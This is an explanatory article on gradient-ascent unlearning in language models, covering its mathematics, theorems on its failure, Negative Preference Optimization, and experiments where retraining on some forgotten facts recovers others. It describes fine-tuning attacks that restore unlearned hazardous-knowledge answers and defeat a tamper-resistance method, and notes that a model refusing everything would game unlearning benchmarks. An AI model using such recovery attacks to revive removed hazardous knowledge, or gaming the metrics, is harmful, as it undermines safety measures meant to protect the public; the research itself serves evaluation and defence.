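# Gradient-Ascent Unlearning as a Test of Whether Negative Updates Erase Knowledge

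## What unlearning is and what would count as erasing knowledge

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose what it learned from particular data, without training a new model from scratch. Gradient-ascent unlearning is its simplest form for language models. Developers run the usual training procedure in reverse on the text they want to remove, which makes the model less likely to produce it. This may not remove the knowledge behind the text, and some of the dispute over the method arises because people use "unlearning" for both outcomes.

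### Probabilities, loss and weights

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the opening "The World Health Organization began in the year", a good model puts most of the probability on 1948 and spreads the rest thinly over the alternatives. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

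The loss measures how badly the model predicted a passage. Each token in the passage adds to the loss the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. The gradient of the loss is a measure, for each weight, of how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over a vast number of passages. Developers call the first and longest stage of training pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of each step, so the loss on the chosen text rises.

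A model does not store a record of a passage at a particular location in its weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a training example in a model the way one deletes a row from a database.

### From deletion requests to gradient ascent

The early motive for unlearning was privacy. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email one of them had received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection, and the email included no instructions for handling them. European law raised the same problem on a larger scale. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to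 be forgotten", lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on that data too, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is legally unsettled. If that reading holds, destroying a whole model because one person in many thousands objects looks excessive, and retraining after every request costs too much, so unlearning was meant to be an alternative to both.

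With generative models, people wanted more kinds of material removed. Copyright holders sued, including the *New York Times*, which claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had trained models on its articles. Safety researchers wanted models without hazardous knowledge, and the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, became a common way to measure progress. Some of the new targets were also harder to define. A withdrawn patient record is a definite item in a dataset, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026) observe in *Position* that a request to forget the novelist Stephen King could mean his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

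Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought gradient ascent to language models. They tried to make a model forget specific sequences of tokens, whereas earlier work had tried to make image classifiers forget whole classes. They took GPT-Neo, a family of openly released models, and picked 200-token passages from its training data that an attacker could extract fairly easily. Then they raised the loss on 32 passages at a time, using two measures to decide when to stop. For extraction likelihood, they gave the model the opening of a passage, at many different lengths, and counted how many ten-token runs in its continuation also occurred in the real one. Memorization accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top-ranked next token is the true one. A passage counted as forgotten once it scored no higher on either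 measure than the average passage the model had never seen.

On the largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, extraction likelihood fell from 70.4% to 1.6% and memorization accuracy from 93.4% to 31.0% after about eleven passes over the 32 passages. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks barely changed, from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model did worse, with its score on dialogue tasks dropping from 9.4 to 2.6. For the large model, unlearning took by their estimate some 3.5 million times less computation than retraining, but these results measure only what the model outputs.

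### The same sign in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on text from elsewhere. The model produces an output, a scoring rule or a second model gives it a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Many algorithms first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of several outputs to the same prompt, and the result is called the advantage. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem four times, and the one correct attempt gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. A training step on a wrong attempt is a negative-advantage update, which makes that attempt less likely. In its simplest form, this update is gradient ascent on text the model has just written, scaled by the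 size of the advantage.

Gradient ascent on a forget set (the data a model is meant to lose) and a penalty in reinforcement learning both lower the probability of an output, so if gradient ascent fails to erase the knowledge behind that output, a penalty might fail in the same way. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that its findings may interest people who use negative gradients in reinforcement learning, but its experiments use gradient ascent and two closely related methods. The similarity between gradient ascent and a penalty doesn't settle whether both fail, because they may differ in which text they make less likely, by how much, and what becomes more likely instead.

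### Three standards of success

The least demanding standard is that the model no longer gives the answer. Most benchmarks test this by checking whether accuracy on questions about the forget set has dropped or whether the output still resembles a reference answer. Yoon and colleagues object that a model which refuses every question would score perfectly. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) illustrated the problem earlier with a hypothetical system that recognizes handwritten digits and whose owners have removed the output for "9". The system now gives every picture of a nine a random label from 0 to 8, but it may still hold everything it learned about nines.

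A stricter standard is that the answer must be hard to recover. A tester acts as an attacker and counts the training steps or examples needed to restore the lost performance. For someone defending against attackers with limited resources, that count may be the only thing that matters. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) explains that the number of steps is a weak measure of what is in the weights unless there is a reliable baseline to compare it with. If performance returns after 100 steps, the model could have recovered hidden knowledge or learned it afresh. Some methods also deliberately slow fine-tuning, which raises the count whether or not any knowledge has been removed.

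The most demanding standard is that the weights carry no information about the answer. Deeb and Roger give it a formal version. Let Y be the correct answer to some question, treated as a random variable, let θ be the weights after the original training, and let U be the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their example is whether the founding year of the World Health Organization was 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Picture two worlds, one for each year, and in each world a model trained on that world's text and then put through the same unlearning. Someone who receives the final weights, and does not know which world they came from, tries to work out the year. The mutual information is zero if no method of any kind lets that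 person do better than a coin toss. The weights may vary for other reasons, such as the random order of the training data, as long as they do not vary with the answer.

Deeb and Roger restrict the criterion to questions that nobody could practically guess. A rough idea of what the World Health Organization is would be enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning procedure should have to remove a model's ability to rule that out.

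Under this definition, if two years are equally likely, the weights can carry at most one bit about which is correct. A model that always answers 1948 carries that bit, but so does a model that unlearning has pushed into always answering 1949, since anyone who knows about the unlearning can reverse the answer. Making the true answer unlikely therefore does not necessarily remove it, and making it too unlikely reveals it. Golatkar and colleagues warned of this "Streisand effect", in which trying to forget a sample makes it more noticeable. The stopping rule of Jang and colleagues has an upper limit but no lower limit, and their largest model ended with an extraction likelihood of 1.6% on the forgotten passages, compared with an average of 5.5% on unseen text. That gap might reveal which passages were forgotten, but they measured the 5.5% on the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model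 may continue all text less faithfully.

Nobody can compute I(U(θ), Y) for a real language model, because there is only one world and usually only one training run. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack that retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others. An attack that reliably recovers the right answers shows that the information is still in the weights. Failure to beat chance only makes erasure more plausible, because the attacker may have used a poor method.

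Measuring forgetting by information predates language-model unlearning. In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues proved an upper limit on what any "readout function", meaning any calculation an attacker might run on the weights, could extract about the forgotten data. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) likewise measures success by the mutual information left between the altered weights and the data. Both works concern information about a set of training examples, whereas Deeb and Roger ask about the answer to one question. The 2019 work also shows that adding enough random noise to the weights erases all the information but makes the model useless, so the difficulty is erasing one thing while keeping the rest.

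Under these standards, *erasure* means that no method can recover the information from the weights. *Suppression* means that the output has become unlikely but the information that produces it is still in the weights. *Gating* is suppression that holds in some contexts but not others, as when a model fails a question in English but answers it in French. Researchers disagree about how to classify gradient ascent, partly because they use different criteria. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify it as removal because its users intend removal, but they conclude from the evidence that it works as suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression because it acts on the probabilities of outputs and has no guaranteed effect on anything else.

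Ren and colleagues think that suppression may be enough for a commercial product, but that complying with a data-protection law may require real removal.

### Matching a model that never saw the data

The field began with a different standard. Ginart and colleagues required that a model, after deletion of a data point, be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without it. Because training involves chance, the deletion procedure had to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Later work required only that the two distributions be close under some measure of distance. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the goal of matching retraining and to call the rest suppression, editing or alignment.

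This standard concerns the influence of data, which can be removed without removing the knowledge. Suppose a company deletes one article that gives the founding year of the World Health Organization. A thousand other pages give it too, so a model retrained without the article still answers 1948, and a correctly unlearned model should do the same. By the mutual-information criterion, nothing has been erased from that model. The two standards agree only when the forget set contains every source from which the model could have learned or inferred the fact, and identifying all those sources is hard. Bogen and colleagues ask what would have to be removed for an image model to lose Spiderman. Leaving out the copyrighted pictures would still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes.

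Yu and colleagues argue that the result of unlearning depends on the order in which a model was trained on its data. For a simplified case, linear regression with more parameters than data, they prove that two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders drift apart exponentially fast under gradient ascent, so they cannot both match the same retrained model. They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, changing only when each model was trained on the dataset it would later unlearn. The change in accuracy on grade-school maths problems after unlearning differed by more than 20% between orders. Their argument covers methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, not methods that also train on a retain set, the data on which the model should keep its performance. For the methods it covers, a mismatch with a retrained model is weak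 evidence that any particular fact has survived, since the mismatch may reflect the order of training.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

A piece of *knowledge*, such as the founding year of the World Health Organization, has a right answer, and a model can have or lack it almost independently of other facts. A *capability*, such as solving unfamiliar equations, is a skill that carries over to cases outside the training data. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as flattering the user or refusing dangerous requests.

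The mutual-information criterion suits knowledge best. Deeb and Roger filtered the WMDP questions before using them, partly because some of them tested skills, and practising one part of a skill can teach the rest. For capabilities, Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to maths problems. After unlearning, it may fail to reproduce any of those solutions but still be better at maths for having seen them. Testing only the original problems would miss this. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing the model on new problems and comparing it with a model that never saw the solutions.

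Dispositions fit the criterion least well. A model that has stopped flattering people still has the words for flattery, which unlearning should leave intact. An attacker has no hidden answer to extract, so a tester has to check whether the tendency comes back, in which situations, and after how much further training. Penalties in reinforcement learning often target dispositions, while most unlearning experiments test facts. As an exception, Yu and colleagues unlearned a safety-training dataset and tracked the probability of refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you". In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of such refusals by 14.9 when safety training had been the first of four stages, but by only 2.9 when it had been the last.

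## What gradient ascent does to a model, step by step

Before producing a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Gradient ascent lowers a token's probability by changing these logits.

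### One step, and the four after it

Suppose developers want a model to stop producing token t. The loss on that token is −log pₜ, which equals −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ is the logit of token j. The slope of this loss is pₜ − 1 with respect to the target's logit and pⱼ with respect to any other logit. Ascent adds η times the slope to each logit, where η is the step size, so the target's logit falls by η(1 − pₜ) and every other logit rises by ηpⱼ.

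Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.7 for the target, 0.2 and 0.1, and let η be 1. The target's logit falls by 0.3, and the others rise by 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.519, 0.244 and 0.111. These add up to 0.873, and dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.594, 0.280 and 0.127. The runner-up gains three times as much as the third token, because each logit rises in proportion to the probability its token already had. Repeating the step gives this sequence:

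| Steps taken | Target | Runner-up | Third token | Next fall in the target's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.280 | 0.127 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.407 | 0.158 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.237 | 0.586 | 0.177 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.766 | 0.154 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.886 | 0.097 | 0.98 |

After five steps, the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than it ever assigned to the right one. The steps also get larger, because the factor 1 − p grows towards one as ascent lowers p. In ordinary training, this factor shrinks towards zero as the model learns a passage, so training slows down by itself.

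The example treats the logits as if developers could adjust them directly. In a real model, developers adjust the weights, and each weight also affects the logits for many other texts. Many different weight changes would lower the same logit. The gradient gives the change that raises the loss fastest for its size, which might not change whatever stores the fact.

### Why ascent does not run training backwards

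*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey, argues that gradient ascent starts a new path and does not retrace the one training took. This is an objection to the usual argument for the method, which is that ascent should remove what descent taught. The three-token example shows the difference. One step of ordinary training raises the target from 0.700 to 0.788, and one step of ascent from there, with the same step size, lowers it only to 0.728. Undoing the training step exactly would require the gradient at the weights before that step, but ascent uses the gradient at the current weights.

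The mismatch is much larger in a full training run. Training mixed the forget set with a huge amount of other text, and each later update started from weights that the forget set had already influenced. Gradient ascent starts from the final weights and uses only the forget set.

Gradient ascent also has no built-in stopping point. In the earlier example of the World Health Organization's founding year, suppose 1948 and 1949 are the only candidates. A model that never learned the fact gives each 50%, while a trained model gives 1948, the right answer, 90%. The first ascent step lowers the logit for 1948 by 0.1η. Once the probability has fallen to 50%, where ascent should stop, the next step lowers the logit by 0.5η, five times as much, and further steps push the probability towards zero. At 1%, the output reveals the right year as clearly as it would at 99%, which is the Streisand effect.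 With many candidates, an attacker can look for the one that is much less likely than in a comparable model that never saw the material.

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) count this overshoot as an error because they require the unlearned model to match a retrained one. They compare the loss on a forgotten passage with the losses on reference passages from outside the training data, both in the unlearned model and in a model that never saw the passage. Unlearning fails this test if the forgotten passage looks either too familiar or too unfamiliar. They also note that there is no set rule for how many ascent steps to run.

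### How general ability collapses

The loss −log p has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can always increase it further. The loss is about 23 when the probability is one in ten billion, and it keeps growing as the probability falls. Reinforcement learning would hardly ever sample an output that rare, but gradient ascent on a fixed forget set trains on it again in every pass.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the damage to this missing limit. They consider a classifier that multiplies its inputs by weights and applies softmax. Even after it has practically stopped predicting the right class for an example, each ascent step moves that class's weights by about the learning rate η times the input. The weights therefore keep changing at a constant rate when the model has nothing left to unlearn on that example.

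They then observed this in Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained the model on all 200 and had it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. TOFU measures "forget quality" as the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model trained only on the other authors. Above 0.05, the test finds no significant difference between the two. When unlearning 1%, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then dropped sharply. At 5% and 10%, it never reached 0.05. General ability quickly fell to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. Forget quality fell too, which makes sense because a model never trained on an author still answers in sentences.

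The damage is greater on some of the other text than on the rest. Linear regression is the simplest case that shows why. A step on one forgotten point moves the weights along that point's input x_f, so the prediction for any other input x changes in proportion to the inner product of x and x_f, which measures how well the two align. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that the gap between ascent and retraining is largest on retained points aligned with the forgotten one.

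Baluta and colleagues found something similar in a translation model with 220 million weights. Unlearning text unlike the rest of the training data took more steps but caused almost no loss in translation quality, whereas unlearning ordinary sentence pairs lowered quality rapidly. The model also unlearned training sentences similar to the targets, but similar sentences from outside the training data were hardly affected. This last result doesn't fit the linear picture well, since alignment alone would affect both groups.

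### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference, the most common fix, minimizes the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. The retain term counteracts ascent steps that make the model worse on retained text. But the forget loss can still grow without limit, so a large enough rise can outweigh any given amount of damage to retained text. The retain term also does not directly protect abilities that the retain set does not exercise.

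This repair was not enough in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On an artificial classification task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain, predictions on the retained data kept drifting away from those of a retrained model, with or without the retain term. On TOFU, gradient difference improved briefly and then declined steeply, as plain ascent did. Stopping early avoids the worst of the decline, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

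### Negative Preference Optimization

Their own repair changes the forget term. They started from Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the probability of each with its probability under a fixed reference model. Unlearning supplies only rejected responses, so they dropped the preferred one. Let π be the current probability of the forgotten response, π_ref its probability before unlearning, and r the ratio π/π_ref. The loss of Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is then

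L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. As π approaches zero this loss approaches zero and stops there, whereas the corresponding loss for gradient ascent, log π, goes to minus infinity.

The size of each step follows by differentiation. Since r^β is exp(β log r), its slope with respect to log r is β r^β, so the slope of L with respect to log r is

(2/β) · β r^β / (1 + r^β) = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

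Multiplying top and bottom by π_ref^β turns this into 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β). The reference probability is fixed, so the gradient of log r with respect to the weights is the same as the gradient of log π, which is exactly what gradient ascent uses. NPO is therefore gradient ascent with each example's gradient multiplied by

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

This agrees with the weight in the paper by Zhang and colleagues. (The proof of their later theorem leaves out the factor of 2, which affects only the constants.)

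At the start π equals π_ref, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 when the response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. With β = 0.1, W is 0.89 and 0.77 at those points, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Because π is the probability of a whole response, it can fall very fast. Halving the probability of each token in a twenty-token answer makes the answer about a million times less likely.

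NPO slows ascent but does not stop it at the point of ignorance, because the weight W depends on how far the probability has fallen from its starting value, not on the probability that a never-trained model would assign. In the example with two founding years, starting from 90% and with β = 1, W is still 0.71 when the model reaches 50%. The next update lowers the logit for 1948 by 0.36η, compared with 0.1η at the start, so NPO also takes the probability below chance. Only after that do its updates become much smaller than those of plain ascent. At 1% they are about one forty-fifth the size.

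On TOFU, when the model had to forget 10% of the data, NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 and preserved most of the model's general ability. After tuning the weight on the retain term, Zhang and colleagues could also make the model forget 50% and 90% of the data. Adding some retain loss also improved forgetting. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a model retrained without the forgotten data would. These results only describe the model's outputs, so experiments that retrain unlearned models are needed to determine whether the facts are gone.

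### Proofs for models with one layer

Most of the theory concerns logistic regression, which multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability for one of two labels. Zhang and colleagues measure a model's distance from its starting point by how far its scores on the forgotten examples have moved. They prove that this distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes plain gradient steps, no more forgotten examples than weights, and forgotten inputs that are nearly orthogonal, meaning almost at right angles to one another. The theorem doesn't include retained data, so it doesn't prove that other abilities collapse. Zhang and colleagues infer that collapse from the theorem and observe it in experiments.

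*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves for the same kind of model that the gradient never shrinks below a positive constant and that the ascent objective goes to minus infinity. The proof uses near-orthogonality, which the theorem does not list as a condition, and the result can fail without it. For example, if two examples to be forgotten have the same input but opposite labels, and the model gives each label a probability of 50%, their gradients cancel and ascent leaves the model unchanged.

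Wuerkaixi and colleagues also consider what happens when deletion requests arrive one after another. Unlearning one dataset lowers the probability p of related data that nobody has yet asked to remove. When a request to remove those data arrives, 1 − p is already large, so ascent takes bigger steps. They prove a version of this for logistic regression and observe the same early drop in probability on TOFU, using NPO with a retain term.

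For overparameterized models, which have more weights than training examples, the results are mixed. Yu and colleagues' theorem that the outcome depends on the order of training covers overparameterized linear regression. But *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of a carefully chosen size unlearns successfully, within small tolerances, when the data are high-dimensional or nearly orthogonal. It covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer, and describes a setting in which the model still generalizes well after unlearning.

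This is compatible with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which relies on a similar assumption about the data. One step of the right size can bring the model close to the retrained one, but many steps take it far past that point. In practice, the developer has no way to know the right size without retraining.

### When the forget set and the retain set overlap

Near-orthogonal data are the easy case, because a step on one example hardly affects the others. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, study data that overlap. They first draw a forget set F at random from the training data. A model retrained without F has never seen it, so its accuracy on F should be close to its accuracy on a test set. They prove that the two accuracies differ by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2|F|ε²). For 1,000 forgotten examples, the probability of a gap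 of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%.

Driving accuracy on such a set towards zero therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that nobody can unlearn random sets without degrading the model, but this is a stronger claim than the inequality supports. The inequality gives the accuracy on F that the model should end with, and does not rule out gradient ascent that stops at that accuracy.

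Their analysis of logistic regression looks at gradient difference. They divide the data into groups that share no inputs, so each group has its own weight, and every example in a group pushes that weight in the same direction. They add a penalty of strength λ on large weights and use an exponential loss because it gives exact solutions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are to be forgotten, and one group has 100 retained examples and 5 forgotten ones. With λ = 0.01, their formulas give this group an original weight of 1.78. Retraining raises it slightly, to 1.81, because the group now makes up a larger share of the data. Gradient difference lowers it to 1.44. Every step towards that solution moves the weight further from its retrained value, so leaving the original model unchanged would have been better.

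The proof of this result requires the ratio of forgotten to retained examples in the group to lie within a range, here about 1% to 11%. (The main text gives only the upper limit.) If the forget set comes entirely from one of several groups, the ratio is above this range. Retraining then lowers the weight, so the first ascent steps move it in the right direction, and ascent again fails by overshooting. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues claim that ascent does harm however early it stops. That is true within the range, but above it stopping early could help.

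In another example, unlearning does damage that later training may not repair. Fourteen training points sit at four positions, with one negative point close to four positive ones, and a two-weight classifier cannot classify every point correctly. The best solution misclassifies the negative point. The developer then asks the classifier to forget two of the four positive points. Retraining without them keeps the same solution, since the two remaining positive points still outnumber the negative one. In gradient difference, ascent on the two forgotten points cancels descent on the two retained points at the same position. The classifier behaves as if that position were empty and moves to a boundary that gets the negative point right and both retained positive points wrong. This boundary is a local minimum, so further training on the retain set can leave the classifier there.

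Their experiments used larger networks and photographs. They compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones and found that most settings of ascent and gradient difference either hardly changed the model or broke it. With only ten random images to forget, some runs seemed to succeed, but picking those runs meant choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the results. On one forget set, gradient difference improved unlearning without breaking the model, using about a quarter of the computation of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

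### From small proofs to large models

The proofs show that ascent can move away from the retrained model even in a logistic regression problem with one weight per group. This refutes the general claim that ascent approximates retraining whatever the data. Because these failures occur without hidden layers, the problem lies in the objective. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues think that larger models may contain such simple cases, but they acknowledge that their proof does not rule out a more complex model or method that avoids the problem.

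How often a language model meets these conditions has to be tested empirically. In logistic regression the inputs are fixed, so the overlap between two examples is fixed too, but a language model computes its own representation of each text, and unlearning changes that representation. The theorem about NPO also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales its steps so that the overall size of the gradient has little effect. If the weight W shrinks for all forgotten examples together, AdamW can undo much of the shrinking. NPO was still more stable in their experiments, so the theorem cannot be the whole explanation.

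These proofs also define failure as distance from a retrained model or from the starting point, not as knowledge surviving in the weights. In the logistic example, if all the data belong to a single group, retraining changes nothing, but gradient difference takes the weight to zero, so the model loses everything it learned from the data, including what it should have kept. Logistic regression has no hidden layer where a fact could survive while the output changes, so these theorems cannot prove that ascent merely suppresses knowledge in a language model.

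## Retraining on some forgotten facts to test for the others

To test whether facts survive in a language model after gradient ascent, Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it only on the others. Retraining on the tested facts may simply teach them again.

### Why the return of V points to hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger take a list of facts that can't be inferred from one another, split it at random into two parts, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. An attacker then retrains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. Suppose T contains the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975), and V contains the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Learning the first date doesn't help the model guess the second. If the retrained model gets the second one right more often than chance, the information must already have been in its weights.

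Retraining on T can bring back V because the same unlearning procedure acted on both parts. If the procedure left the facts in place and only made the model avoid giving dates for historical events, retraining on T would undo that avoidance for V as well. If the procedure removed the facts, the retrained model's answers about V would be guesses.

Written as a formula, the developers' task is to find the unlearning procedure

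U* = argmin_U max_A E[accuracy on V of A_T(U_{T∪V}(θ))]

where θ is the original model, A is an attack that may use T, and the average E runs over random splits of the facts. The developers want even the best attack to do badly. But no experiment can try every attack, and Deeb and Roger mostly study one, so their scores on V are a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

The argument also depends on T and V being independent. A model that never learned either part should gain nothing on V from training on T.

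*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) presented the work to a wider audience, and a reader asked whether the test was too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, and a little retraining could then restore everything. The reply was that if retraining can fill the hole so easily, an attacker may still be able to get the information out. The objection is weaker still for unguessable facts, because T doesn't contain the information needed to fill the hole correctly.

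### Four datasets and one attack

Most of the experiments use Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Deeb and Roger prepared four datasets:

- **Years** pairs major events of the twentieth century with their dates.
- **MMLU** is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They sorted its subjects into ten categories with little in common, and used four for T, one for V and five as the retain set.
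- **WMDP-Deduped** is a reduced version of the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Removing skill-based questions and near-duplicates cut 3,260 questions on biology and cyber security to 785.
- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random birth years. The model could not have learned these in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning.

In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. For unlearning they used plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from the multiple-choice questions, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", then they retrained and tested on the questions themselves, each with four options. A method that blocks only one wording of a fact would therefore look weak even before retraining.

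They compared gradient difference with two other unlearning methods. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text and tries to keep it unchanged on other text. Random Incorrect Answer trains the model on wrong answers as though they were true. In the main comparison, the unlearned model could lose at most 5% of its original accuracy on the retain set, so that a method couldn't appear to succeed by badly damaging the model.

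For the attack, they retrained on T for six passes at each of six learning rates, took the best score on V, and averaged the result over two choices of V. Retraining worked best when the model had to predict the whole question, the letter of the right option and the answer. They estimated the sampling error at no more than about 5.5 percentage points. Choosing the best score on V also slightly inflates the attack's result, although they scored the original model the same way.

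### Recovery of facts from pretraining

Retraining on multiple-choice questions can improve a model's score just by giving it practice with the format. Deeb and Roger therefore retrain the original model on T as well and define

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, as long as it stayed within the 5% limit. Gradient difference and RMU had both lowered accuracy substantially before the retraining. Random Incorrect Answer had lowered it less, so part of its high recovery rate comes from facts it had never suppressed.

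A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scores 65% after retraining, the unlearned model scores about 57%, so it has regained 32 of the 40 points above chance, or 80%. In this example, a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of about 38%, well below the rate in these experiments.

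Roger reports that no method came close to halving accuracy on V after retraining, even when the unlearning was strong enough to begin destroying the model. He later withdrew this claim for the birthdays. Deeb and Roger also attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wider search over learning rates, they reached an accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

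The main weakness of these results is that Deeb and Roger checked independence directly only for the birthdays. For the other datasets, they relied on separating topics and removing similar questions. A model might still guess some answers in V from general knowledge or from the way the options are written. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found signs of this in the cyber-security questions. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is small, and option length cannot explain the results for Years, where all four options are dates of the same length.

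### The exception: invented birthdays

On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate after gradient difference was under 35%. The original model cannot score above 100%, so the unlearned model's accuracy on V must have been under 35%. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never been taught any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2%. The gap is less than four points, which is within the sampling error. This attack therefore gave no evidence that the unlearned model knew more about the birthdays in V than a model that had never seen them.

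A score of 31.2% is compatible with guessing. On 157 four-option questions, a model that guesses would score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and 31.2% was the highest result. The score therefore doesn't suggest that birthdays in T reveal birthdays in V.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the attack can revive birthdays at all by hiding some on purpose. They fine-tuned the model on the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then ran gradient difference with the first half frozen, so that unlearning could not change any of the weights trained on the birthdays. Accuracy dropped to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. (Another version of the paper gives 32% and 92%.) The attack can therefore revive birthdays that are still in the weights, which makes the low score after ordinary gradient difference look more like removal.

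But this check covers only one way of hiding facts. Deeb and Roger had to search extensively for settings and try repeatedly before the unlearning worked with half the model frozen. They say it is unclear how well the result carries over to knowledge hidden in less artificial ways.

Deeb and Roger found the exception after correcting their dataset. In the first version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining on T recovered the facts. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, they replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiments. In the new experiments, retraining failed to recover most of the information after either gradient difference or Random Incorrect Answer. Their note on the correction doesn't explain why a few duplicates made such a difference.

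### Shallow fine-tuning or random facts?

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily undo. Pretraining may store a fact more deeply because the fact appears in many contexts and training continues long afterwards. If so, gradient difference did remove the birthdays, but they were unusually easy to remove.

A reader of Roger's post suggested another explanation: birthdays for invented people are unrelated, so the model has to memorize each one separately. Retraining on some of them might then have no effect on the rest, even if the rest are still in the weights. In the stress test, however, retraining on some birthdays did revive others, which counts against the strongest form of this idea. A reply to the comment also pointed out that the exact dates in Years seem nearly as unrelated as the birthdays. If unrelated facts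 were harder to recover this way, recovery should have been lower for Years than for WMDP or MMLU, but it was about the same for all three.

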